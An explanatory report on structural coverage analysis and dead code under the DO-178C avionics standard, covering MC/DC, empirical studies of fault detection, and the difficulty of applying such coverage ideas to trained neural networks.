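# Structural Coverage and Dead Code in Safety-Critical Software, and Their Counterparts for Neural Networks

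## Certification, testing and neural networks: the terms needed

Structural coverage analysis is a check of a program's tests. Engineers run the tests, record which parts of the code ran, and find out why the rest did not. Aviation authorities expect this check for software whose failure could seriously endanger an aircraft, because nobody can test such software completely.

Testing every possible input is impractical even for small programs. A routine that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a machine running a million tests a second would need some 585,000 years to try them all. The behavior of larger systems also depends on earlier inputs, which adds more cases to test. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how a manufacturer can show that aircraft systems are safe. According to this document, exhaustive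 testing may suit simple systems, but for complex ones it is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

Sampling does not obviously solve the problem either. A factory can break a few bolts from a batch and infer the strength of the others, but every copy of a program contains the same errors and shows them on the same inputs. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) warned in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for engineers and certifiers, that the usual statistical methods of quality assurance do not carry over from physical devices to software. They called drawing any conclusion about software quality without testing every input "fraught with danger". A certifier, who decides whether to approve the aircraft, therefore needs another reason to believe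 that the testing was enough.

### DO-178C and the software levels

The FAA's general answer is development assurance, which is planned, systematic work intended to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, sets out this work for airborne software. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, produced it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study of the reasoning implicit in the document, dates the first version to 1982. A revision followed in 1985 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. DO-178C, finished in November 2011, is an update of DO-178B, so most of what engineers wrote about the older version still applies.

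The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance with the regulations, but not the only one. A developer who chooses it must satisfy all the objectives that apply to the software. An objective is a result to reach, such as having tests for every requirement. DO-178C also describes activities for reaching the objectives, and the developer may propose other activities.

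The number of objectives depends on the software level, which reflects how severe the consequences could be if the software malfunctioned. Engineers determine the level in a safety assessment of the whole system before they apply DO-178C. They place each failure condition (a state of the aircraft caused by failures or errors) in one of five classes.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Objectives |
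|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 26 |
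| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 |

The step from Level B to Level A is somewhat larger than it looks. Level A requires independence for 30 objectives, compared with 18 at Level B, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work may not be its author. Level A also adds MC/DC, a strict coverage measure that requires tests to show that each term in a logical expression can affect the result on its own.

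The probabilities in the table apply to failure conditions, so they do not require Level A software to fail less than once in a billion hours. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, and it counts a mistake in the code as an error, which may cause a failure but is not one itself. Developers satisfy the objectives instead of demonstrating a failure rate. They could not demonstrate this one by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

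In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway states an inference that DO-178C leaves implicit. If the requirements given to the software team already include everything needed for safety, then software that meets them is safe, and the team can concentrate on correctness. Holloway adds that correctness does not imply safety in general, and that it does here only because a separate safety process is supposed to have supplied a complete set of requirements.

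### Tracing code to requirements

Suppose an airliner's safety assessment shows that the crew must get a warning if they come in to land with the wheels up. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do. In this case, it must sound a horn whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. The team then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to work from. They specify, for example, which sensor signal counts as "locked" and how often to read it.

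Traceability is the documented chain of links from the system requirements, through the high-level and low-level requirements, to the source code, and from each requirement to its tests and their results. A reviewer can start from a requirement and check that some code implements it and some test verifies it, or start from a line of code and check which requirement it implements.

Now suppose the program contains a line that silences the horn while a maintenance switch is on, and no requirement mentions the switch. The line might be left over from the workshop, or it might be a sensible feature that nobody wrote down. Design work often produces such details. DO-178C calls them derived requirements, and the team must document and test them like any other requirements. If the team forgets to document one, it probably won't have a test, and nobody could tell from the list of requirements that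 a test is missing.

### The two steps of coverage analysis

Testing under DO-178C is requirements-based, meaning the tester works out inputs and expected results from what the software is supposed to do, not from its code. For the horn, the tester might check that it sounds at 400 feet with the gear up and stays silent at 400 feet with the gear down and at 600 feet with the gear up. Robustness tests would add abnormal inputs, such as an altimeter reading of −3,000 feet or no reading at all.

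Requirements coverage analysis comes first. An analyst confirms that each requirement has both normal and robustness test cases. The analysis covers high-level and low-level requirements at Levels A to C, but only high-level requirements at Level D. The horn passes this step. All its tests pass too, and none of them involves the maintenance switch.

In the second step, structural coverage analysis, the analyst measures how much of the code those same tests exercised. This reveals that the line that silences the horn never ran, and the team must explain why. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, gives four possible explanations for such a gap: a missing requirement, a missing test, code that should not be there, or code meant only for other configurations. The team may not close the gap by reading the line, writing a test that flips the switch, and recording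 whatever happens as the expected result. RTCA's explanatory material, quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues, rules this out because such a test judges the code against itself. Such a test also could never reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement. Any further test has to come from a requirement, even if the team has to write a new one. Level D does not require structural coverage analysis, so a developer at that level could miss the switch and still satisfy every objective.

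Even a good tester with good requirements needs the second step, because requirements do not determine how the code is written. Hayhurst and colleagues take the requirement to assign to x twice the value of y, which a programmer can write as `x := 2 * y`, `x := y + y` or `x := y / 0.5`. Another of their examples is a program that monitors a stop light. One programmer sets `Red_On` to true when the red light is on; another sets it to true when neither the green nor the yellow light is on. Hayhurst and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, which is correct while exactly one light is on. If all three lights fail, the first version gives false and the second gives true. A tester who sees only the requirement has no particular reason to suspect that the versions differ in that case.

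A test oracle is whatever is used to judge whether a test's output is correct. For the horn, the oracle is the requirement, which specifies whether the horn should sound at 400 feet with the gear up. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a whole set of tests is sufficient, such as "every requirement has a test" or "every statement has run".

A program can satisfy both rules, with a perfect oracle, and still be wrong. For example, a programmer might implement the doubling requirement by mistake as `x := y * y`. The tester tries y = 2, expects 4 and gets 4. The only requirement has a test and the only statement has run, yet the program is wrong for every value of y except 0 and 2. NASA's handbook makes the same point that executing code in a test does not mean the code has been tested in every situation. An adequacy criterion gives people a defensible place to stop testing,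 but what they can conclude about the inputs they did not try is a separate and harder question.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one more number, the bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. A very common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers arrange neurons in layers so that the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

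Here is a network with three neurons. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer has two ReLU neurons with activations h₁ and h₂, and the last layer has a single neuron, without ReLU, that gives the output y:

- h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(−1·x₁ + 2·x₂ − 1)
- y = 3·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0.5

For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the sum inside the first neuron is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so h₁ = 2. The sum inside the second is −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, so ReLU gives h₂ = 0. The output is 3·2 − 2·0 + 0.5 = 6.5. The second neuron is inactive on this input and contributes nothing to the output. It is active only when 2·x₂ > x₁ + 1.

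A person chose this network's six weights and three biases. A practical network may have thousands to many billions of such numbers, and training sets their values. The developer fixes the number of layers and neurons, starts with random weights, and trains the network on examples with known correct outputs. For each example or small batch, the training program computes the output, measures the error, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

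One such step shows how training sets a weight. Suppose the right answer for the input above is 6 and the error is the squared difference, (6.5 − 6)² = 0.25. The error grows at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × h₁ = 2 as the weight 3 in the last neuron increases. With a step size of 0.01, the training program therefore lowers that weight by 0.02, to 2.98. The weight −2 does not change, because the neuron it belongs with was inactive and so had no effect on the error. The program adjusts the other weights the same way and moves on to the next example, perhaps millions of times.

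A reviewer could ask which requirement led to the 2.98, just as they could for the line that silenced the horn, but no requirement led to the 2.98. The number came from an example, a step size and the values the weights happened to have beforehand. The network as a whole can have requirements, such as finding the runway in a stated share of camera images, and people who label the images can serve as the oracle for each one. But there are no low-level requirements, like those a programmer works from, between the requirement for the whole network and the individual weights, so there is no written statement of what any given weight or neuron is for.

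In ordinary software, someone has to explain any code that the tests leave unexercised, and may thereby discover a function that nobody intended. To find something that could do the same for a trained network, engineers have tried measuring which neurons the tests activate, measuring how well the tests cover the possible inputs, proving properties over whole regions of inputs, and removing the parts of a network that never become active. It is far from obvious that any of these methods can show that no unintended function remains untested.

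## Structural coverage criteria, from statements to MC/DC

The line that silenced the horn was found because no test ran it, but many mistakes are in lines that tests do run. If a programmer types `or` where the requirement means `and`, every line can still be executed, and the tests will all pass if they use only inputs on which the two versions agree. The stricter coverage criteria therefore measure how thoroughly tests exercise the logical expressions that determine what a program does next.

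Suppose the horn routine checks the left and right legs of the landing gear separately:

`if (left_unlocked or right_unlocked) and below_500_feet then sound_horn; end if;`

The expression between `if` and `then` is a decision. The three terms in it are conditions, which are true or false and contain no `and`, `or` or `not`. If we call them A, B and C, the decision is (A or B) and C. We can describe a test with three letters, each T or F, that give the values of A, B and C in order. TFT, for example, describes an aircraft below 500 feet with its left leg unlocked and its right leg locked.

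### Six ways to cover a decision

Hayhurst and colleagues rank six criteria by strength. Statement coverage, the weakest, requires every executable statement to run at least once. The single test TFT achieves this for the horn routine, because the decision is true and the horn sounds. The test would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the decision and written only `sound_horn`, and statement coverage requires no test in which the horn stays silent. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the testing author Glenford Myers, who called the criterion "so weak that it is generally considered useless". This is a little harsh, because statement coverage is enough to expose the line with the maintenance switch, but it is fair for mistakes in logic.

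Decision coverage requires every decision to evaluate to both true and false during testing. Adding TFF, which has the same gear position at a higher altitude, achieves this and catches the fault where the horn never stops. But both tests use the same gear position, so a routine that ignores the gear and sounds the horn on every approach below 500 feet still passes.

Condition coverage requires every condition, instead of every decision, to be true at least once and false at least once. TTF and FFT satisfy it, but the horn should be silent in both, so a horn that never works would pass. Condition/decision coverage combines the two requirements, so that horn would fail. However, TTT and FFF satisfy the combined criterion, and because all three conditions change together, a routine that checks only the left leg would produce the same results as one that checks all three.

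MC/DC, or modified condition/decision coverage, deals with this by requiring the tests to show that each condition affects the outcome independently. The standard reference for it is Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*. The full definition has four parts:

- the tests use every point of entry and exit in the program
- every decision takes both outcomes
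- every condition takes both values
- for every condition, the tests show that it can change the outcome of its decision by itself

MC/DC applies to all Boolean expressions, including those whose result the program only stores, as in `warn := A and B`. It applies to each decision separately, so splitting a decision into two smaller ones can change which tests satisfy MC/DC. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2014) investigated this effect.

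The strongest of the six, multiple-condition coverage, requires every possible combination of values. For the horn there are eight.

DO-178C requires statement coverage at Levels A, B and C, decision coverage at Levels A and B, and MC/DC at Level A only. It does not require the other three criteria at any level.

### Four tests for the horn

These four tests achieve MC/DC for (A or B) and C:

| Test (A, B, C) | Situation | Correct result |
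|---|---|---|
| TFT | left leg unlocked, below 500 feet | horn sounds |
| FTT | right leg unlocked, below 500 feet | horn sounds |
| FFT | both legs locked, below 500 feet | silent |
| TFF | left leg unlocked, above 500 feet | silent |

TFT and FFT differ only in A, and the horn sounds in one but not the other, so they show the independent effect of A. Such a pair is called an independence pair. FTT and FFT form one for B, and TFT and TFF form one for C. TFT and FFT each belong to two pairs, so the three conditions need four tests instead of six.

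In general, a decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for multiple-condition coverage. With three inputs, that means four tests against eight, but real decisions can be much larger. For an FAA study, *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, Chilenski (2001) collected some 20,000 Boolean expressions from the Level A software of five pieces of airliner equipment. About 81% of them had a single condition, but 296 had six or more, and two had between 36 and 76. At 100 tests a second, testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 inputs would take nearly 22 years, while the 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

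The tests that MC/DC leaves out can matter, however. In the table, the two legs are never unlocked at the same time. If the programmer writes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two terms is true, instead of "or", the routine becomes (A xor B) and C. It passes all four tests, but the horn stays silent when an aircraft comes in to land with both legs up. MC/DC by itself does not require a test of this case, though a tester working from the requirement would almost certainly include one, because this is the situation the horn was required for.

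Chilenski models an error as code that computes the wrong Boolean function, which makes it possible to count the errors the horn's tests could miss. Three conditions have eight combinations of values, and a function assigns true or false to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions, of which 255 are wrong. The four MC/DC tests check the result for four combinations and leave the other four unchecked, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 wrong functions pass. The two tests that suffice for decision coverage let 63 pass, and the one test that suffices for statement coverage lets 127 pass. This count treats all wrong functions as equally likely, but programmers make some mistakes far more often than others.

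In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen looked at three kinds of mistake that programmers make. They found that tests that achieve MC/DC for the correct expression are likely to catch a single wrong operator, such as `or` for `and`, with a reservation about exclusive or. Such tests should also catch a single wrong variable, unless the right and wrong variables have the same value in every test. Whether they catch misplaced parentheses is less predictable. Suppose the programmer writes A or (B and C) for the horn. The test TFF catches this, because the faulty horn sounds above 500 feet. But FTF could replace TFF and still satisfy MC/DC, since it forms a pair with FTT that shows the effect of C. The faulty routine would then pass every test. So a developer can report 100% MC/DC with either test, but will find the mistake only with TFF.

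None of these criteria covers the parts of a condition, either. "Below 500 feet" compares two numbers, and MC/DC requires only that it be true in some tests and false in others. Tests at 100 feet and 10,000 feet meet this requirement, even if the programmer typed 5,000 instead of 500. Chilenski defines an extension that covers comparisons, but the definition of MC/DC in DO-178B does not include it.

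### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The two tests in each independence pair above differ in exactly one condition, so only that condition can have caused the different outcome. Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC, and it is the form DO-178B defines. Testers cannot satisfy it when a condition appears twice in a decision. Under DO-178B, (A and B) or (A and C) has four conditions, because each appearance of A counts separately. To show the effect of the first A, a tester would have to change it while holding the second A fixed, which is impossible because they are the same variable.

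In theory this is a serious limitation. Chilenski counted the Boolean functions that depend on all four of their conditions and found that only 2,154 of 64,594 can be written with each condition appearing once. For five conditions, only 19,286 of about 4.3 billion can. But programmers don't pick functions at random. After examining the avionics expressions, Chilenski concluded that the problem may be smaller in practice than some people had claimed.

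The masking form of MC/DC allows other conditions to change as long as they cannot affect the outcome. To define this exactly, Chilenski uses the Boolean difference, which compares a function's value before and after one condition is flipped. For the horn, with F(A, B, C) = (A or B) and C, the difference with respect to A is

F(T, B, C) xor F(F, B, C) = C xor (B and C) = C and not B.

In words, the left leg matters only when the aircraft is low and the right leg is locked. In the same way, C matters whenever A or B is true. Two tests form a masking pair for a condition if

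- the condition has a different value in each test,
- the decision has a different outcome in each test, and
- the Boolean difference for that condition is true in both tests.

TFT and FTF are therefore a masking pair for C. All three conditions change between them, but "A or B" is true both times, so the change in the gear cannot explain why the horn stopped. Under the unique-cause rule there are three possible pairs for C, because A and B have to stay at TT, TF or FT. The masking rule lets any of these three combinations appear in the first test and any of them in the second, which gives nine pairs. (Chilenski gets the same counts, three and nine, for A in the expression A or (B and C).)

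Because masking accepts more pairs of tests, the tests a developer has already written from the requirements are more likely to achieve MC/DC. Masking can also reduce the number of tests needed. The decision (A and B) or (C and D) has four conditions and needs five tests under the unique-cause rule, but with masking it needs only four, such as TTFF, FFTT, FTFT and TFTF. For instance, TTFF and FTFT show the effect of A. D also changes, but "C and D" is false in both tests.

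Chilenski compared unique-cause, masking, and a hybrid form that permits masking only for conditions that cannot vary independently. The comparison used a theoretical model, the expressions from the five pieces of equipment, and expressions with deliberately inserted faults. Masking is looser than unique-cause and could need fewer tests, but the probability of detecting an error was nearly the same for all three forms. Chilenski therefore recommended masking as the preferred form, and the revised definition in DO-178C accepts it.

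### Object code and coupling

All these criteria apply to source code, the text that programmers write. The aircraft's computer runs object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source, and the two do not always correspond closely. Hayhurst and colleagues cite Boris Beizer's estimate that tests covering 100% of the source statements in logic-heavy code might cover 75% or less of the object code statements.

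Developers may measure coverage on the source code at Levels A to C. At Level A, if the compiler generates instructions that they cannot trace directly to source statements, they must also verify that those instructions are correct. For example, a compiler might add an array bounds check, with a branch to an error handler that appears nowhere in the source. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, many people wrongly believe that this verification requires achieving MC/DC on the object code.

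A developer can measure coverage on the object code instead, but has to show that the result is equivalent to coverage of the source. Many languages use short-circuit evaluation, in which the computer stops evaluating a decision as soon as its outcome is settled. Each condition then becomes a branch instruction that can go two ways. Tests that make every branch go both ways do not always achieve MC/DC, although engineers long assumed they did. For the horn, three tests are enough to make every branch go both ways. In TFT the computer evaluates A as true, skips B and evaluates C as true. In FFT it evaluates A and B as false and skips C. In FTF it evaluates A as false, B as true and C as false. But a routine that ignored the right leg would give the same three results, so these tests do not achieve MC/DC.

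Statement and decision coverage also give little evidence of how the parts of a program work together, so DO-178C also requires coverage of data coupling and control coupling at Levels A to C. Data coupling means that one component depends on data from another, and control coupling means that one component influences whether or when another runs. Suppose one component calculates the altitude in meters, but the horn routine reads it as feet. Separate tests of the two components can pass and achieve full MC/DC, yet in the assembled program the horn would start at 500 meters (about 1,640 feet) instead of 500 feet. For coupling coverage, the analyst must confirm that the requirements-based tests exercised the connection, with the horn routine using an altitude that the other component calculated.

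### Other standards and compiler support

Standards in other industries use the same criteria but phrase them as recommendations. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four integrity levels, from A to D (the most demanding). It recommends MC/DC at levels A to C and "highly recommends" it at D. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, also has four levels, and highly recommends MC/DC only at the highest.

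MC/DC measurement used to need specialized tools, but the widely used free compiler Clang now has it built in. Clang has supported it since version 18, according to *XEN* (Dehghan, 2025), a patch to make the feature usable with the Xen hypervisor. Developers have also proposed adding it to the Linux kernel's build options in a patch called *llvm-cov*. The patch includes a warning that the feature still did not cover some expressions as of version 19 of LLVM, the project that includes Clang.

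LLVM's manual *Source-based Code Coverage* describes a form of MC/DC in which conditions skipped by short-circuit evaluation may count as masked. The default limits are 32,767 conditions in an expression and about 2.1 billion possible combinations, and developers can lower them to save memory. If an expression exceeds a limit, Clang warns the developer and leaves it out of the MC/DC figures. A developer who sees 100% should therefore also check the warnings, because the omitted expressions are likely to be the most complicated. For certification, the developer would also have to qualify the tool by providing evidence that its measurements are trustworthy, unless they checked the results in some other way.

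### Evidence on fault finding

MC/DC has a reputation for being expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents said the requirement was difficult to meet, and 74% called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. The expense would be easier to justify if higher coverage reliably meant fewer faults, but the research on this is much less clear than Rapita Systems' *What is MC/DC?* suggests. That introduction, by a company that sells testing tools, says that code with a higher percentage of coverage is less likely to contain bugs.

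The best-known case study in favor of MC/DC is Dupuy and Leveson's *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* (2000). HETE-2 was a small science satellite that MIT was building for NASA, and the study examined the software that controlled its orientation, about 6,000 lines of C. Dupuy and Leveson first tested the software against its specification, using a simulator of the spacecraft and its surroundings. Then they measured coverage and designed more tests to fill the gaps.

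The tests from the specification found several errors, including a threshold set a thousand times too high. Most of the code they had not covered was for handling errors. For instance, no test had simulated a magnetometer failure, so the code that switches to the backup had never fully run. Most of the additional tests showed that the software was correct, but one that fed in a bad magnetometer value crashed the program.

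The most important error involved the satellite's solar paddles. An early version of the software recorded them as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but some of the code still checked whether the value was 1. That code therefore used the figures for stowed paddles after the paddles had opened. The two sets of figures were similar enough that the simulations looked normal, and Dupuy and Leveson found the error only when they investigated why one branch never ran.

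Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a lower level of coverage would not have been enough for this software, but their details support a more modest conclusion. They describe one problem that MC/DC exposed and that tests for decision coverage or condition/decision coverage could have missed, and they say it was not crucial and would have caused no damage. Decision coverage could also have exposed the paddle error. They attribute this to luck, because the decision happened to contain an `or` where the similar one contained an `and`. That is a reasonable point about what might have happened in another program, but it isn't evidence that only MC/DC found a serious error in this one.

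Measuring coverage and designing the additional tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Little of this was due to MC/DC, since only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC is the same as decision coverage. Dupuy and Leveson point out that a single case is not conclusive. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time writing more tests from the specification, so we can't tell how many of the errors such tests would have found.

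The lack of such a comparison matters because a larger set of tests usually covers more code and finds more faults, so coverage and fault finding will rise together even if coverage contributes nothing by itself. According to the summary by Gay, Staats and colleagues in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault finding once they controlled for the number of tests. They also found that stronger criteria did not necessarily go with better fault finding. This comparison is arguably somewhat artificial, because a tester who finds a gap in coverage normally adds a test, and holding the number of tests fixed removes that part of coverage's usefulness. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a coverage percentage as a measure of how many faults remain.

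How the tests were produced also matters. Tests written for another purpose can reach the same coverage percentage as tests generated to raise coverage. When there is a coverage gap, Chilenski advises improving the method of deriving tests from requirements rather than generating tests from the code. But software can now automatically generate tests that satisfy a coverage criterion, which is a tempting way to meet an expensive requirement.

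Gay and colleagues tested what happens when developers give in to this temptation. They used seven systems: four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to a patient. For each system they made 250 mutants, copies with one small deliberate fault such as a changed operator, and discarded those that behaved the same as the original. They generated tests with a model checker, a program that searches for a counterexample to a claim. If the claim is that a certain condition can never affect its decision, the counterexample is a test in which it does. They compared the resulting sets of tests with random sets of the same size.

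In a second comparison, Gay and colleagues started from 1,000 random tests and selected smaller sets that had the same coverage as the full set. This is closer to using coverage as a measurement, because nobody designed the individual tests to achieve that coverage. The table gives the median percentage of mutants found when the oracle checked only the system's outputs.

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size | Random, selected for MC/DC | Random, same size |
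|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 87.7 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

On all four avionics systems, the tests generated for MC/DC achieved at least 95% MC/DC but found fewer faults than random tests. On the first cockpit display, they found about half as many. Selecting random tests by their coverage helped slightly on three of the four systems, and the difference on the fourth could easily be due to chance.

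The other three systems show the opposite pattern. Random tests rarely get far into their logic (they reached 49% MC/DC on the docking system, compared with 92% for the generated tests), so targeting specific parts of the code helped a great deal. The generated tests still missed well over half of the faults in each of these systems.

Gay and colleagues think the generated tests did badly on outputs because their effects were often masked. The model checker produces the shortest test that meets the coverage requirement, typically one or two steps long. Such a test can make a condition change its decision but end before the effect reaches an output. One version of the infusion pump manager contained real faults, and its results fit this explanation. When the oracle also checked all internal variables, 46.0% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 34.4% of the random ones. When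 it checked only the outputs, 1.8% of the generated tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random ones, so the faults the generated tests triggered were almost never visible in the outputs.

The study shows that two test sets with similar MC/DC coverage can differ greatly in the faults they find, and that the choice of oracle can matter as much as the choice of tests. It does not directly measure how well MC/DC works under DO-178C, because none of its tests came from requirements.

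Gay and colleagues also tried Observable MC/DC, a stricter criterion that requires a condition's effect to reach a point where the oracle can detect it. With the output-only oracle, tests generated for this criterion found 90.5% of the mutants on the first cockpit display, up from 18.6% with ordinary MC/DC. Much of the improvement probably came from having more tests, because random test sets of matching size also improved, from 36.0% to 83.5%. With the same oracle, the Observable MC/DC tests found more mutants than random tests on all seven systems, although they found only 26.9% on the docking system.

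## Dead, extraneous and deactivated code, and the argument for completeness

A coverage percentage is a poor guide to how many faults remain, but the development team must resolve every gap in coverage. Depending on the cause, they write another test, add a missing requirement, delete the code, or show that the code cannot run by accident.

### Definitions and examples

The glossary of DO-178C has three terms for code that may need such an explanation:

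- Extraneous code is code or data that traces to no system or software requirement. Dead code is one example. Another is old code that stayed in the program by mistake after the team had removed its requirements and tests.
- Dead code is executable object code or data that exists because of a development error and that no operational configuration of the target computer can execute or use. It traces to no requirement.
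- Deactivated code is executable object code or data that traces to a requirement but, by design, either should never run or runs only in certain configurations.

DO-178B had no term for extraneous code. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, describes it as an extension of dead code to all code that results from an error, whether or not it can run. The extension was useful because it covers code like the line that silences the horn while the maintenance switch is on, which nobody required but which isn't dead because it can run.

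DO-178C also made the definition of deactivated code stricter. The DO-178B definition, which the international programming languages working group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 quotes in slightly shortened form, only requires the code to be there by design. DO-178C adds that the code must trace to a requirement, so a developer cannot justify leftover code just by calling it deactivated.

The following fragments might all appear in the horn program of an airliner with two altimeters:

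```
if altitude < 500 then low := true;
elsif altitude < 300 then very_low := true; end if;

if maintenance_switch then horn_on := false; end if;

if freighter_pin then limit := 700; end if;

function mean (total, count) is
   if count = 0 then return 0; end if;
   return total / count;

function arctan (x) is ...      -- nothing calls this
```

| Fragment | Can it run on this airliner? | Does it trace to a requirement? | Category |
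|---|---|---|---|
| 300-foot branch | no | no | dead, and so extraneous |
| Maintenance switch | yes | no | extraneous, not dead |
| Freighter option | no, only where the pin is set | yes | deactivated |
| Check for a count of zero | no, the count is always 2 | yes | neither |
| Arctangent function | no | yes, a requirement for the library | deactivated |

The program can never reach the 300-foot branch because every altitude below 300 feet is also below 500. The table assumes that no requirement mentions 300 feet. If one does, the branch is a faulty implementation of that requirement rather than dead code, and a requirements-based test at 200 feet should have failed.

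The check for a count of zero is a defensive check, which a programmer adds in case another part of the program malfunctions. DO-178C excludes such checks from its definition of dead code. The DO-178B definition, as quoted by the tool vendor Security Reviewer, excludes only embedded identifiers, such as a version number stored in the program. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, describes DO-178C's longer list of exceptions as things people often mistake for dead code.

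Even under the exception, the check needs a requirement. Pothon reports that, according to RTCA's supporting material, defensive programming in general still requires somebody to specify the correct response to an abnormal input. The response matters here because an average altitude of 0 feet would sound the horn.

The same arctangent function is deactivated code if the library came with requirements and extraneous code if it did not.

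NASA's handbook defines these terms differently. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* uses "dead" for unused functions, for branches that the current configuration can't reach, and for code that runs but whose result is never used. The freighter option and the arctangent function are therefore both dead by NASA's definition. NASA's *Code Coverage Measurements* also describes deactivated code as tracing to no requirement of the current system, whereas DO-178C requires it to trace to one. An engineer who moves from one set of documents to the other can therefore use a familiar term with the wrong meaning.

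Coverage analysis has particular trouble with code whose result is never used. If the program computes `old_limit := limit * 2` and never uses `old_limit` again, the line runs in every test and the coverage report shows nothing unusual. AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code*, a course by a company that makes programming tools, calls this kind of code "dead" to distinguish it from unreachable code, and describes it as much harder to detect.

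### Resolving a gap

Suppose the coverage report for the horn program lists several pieces of code that no test has run. The simplest explanation is that the code implements a requirement but the tester forgot a case, such as an altimeter that gives no reading. The team then writes the missing test from the requirement. It should probably also ask why the earlier requirements coverage analysis didn't reveal the gap, since the same oversight may affect other requirements whose code ran anyway.

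A missing requirement takes more work. For example, a programmer might have added two lines that keep the horn sounding for three seconds so that it doesn't stutter when the aircraft's altitude reading flickers around 500 feet. The code is sensible, but nobody has agreed to it. The team has to write a derived requirement, give the reason for it, and pass both to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment. According to Pothon, DO-178C made it explicit that the reason must be given. The safety engineers may know something the programmer didn't, such as that three extra seconds of horn could drown out another warning. The team writes a test only after these steps.

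If the code is extraneous, the team should remove it. Pothon makes one exception, allowing it to stay in the source if the developer shows that it is absent from the executable object code and has procedures to keep it out of future releases. The 300-foot branch might qualify, because a good compiler can detect that it never runs and omit it.

NASA is more permissive. Its *Dead Code Exclusion* allows unreachable code to remain if an engineering analysis describes what the code does, compares removing it with keeping it, and explains why keeping it does not endanger the mission. The difference is partly because missions reuse software from earlier missions, including features they don't need. Each mission tests only its own requirements, so the unneeded code may never have been tested for the spacecraft that carries it.

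The risk of leaving such code in place is that it might run. *Dead Code Elimination*, a page by the US research organization MITRE, warns that someone could force unreachable code to execute, by accident or on purpose. But removing the code also has risks, which grow as the project goes on. Deleting even a few lines moves instructions to other addresses and may shift timing, and another component may rely on something the deleted code did. For instance, the routine that reads the maintenance switch might also clear a buffer that the altimeter shares. NASA tells developers to check that no other process uses the code before they remove it.

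Removing code late also means that the tests the program has already passed were run on a version that no longer exists. The team has to work out what the removal could have affected and repeat the relevant verification, which is a good reason to look for unneeded code early. In the example schedule in NASA's guidance, a project identifies the capabilities it doesn't need by the preliminary design review and removes the risky ones in the next phase, well before acceptance testing.

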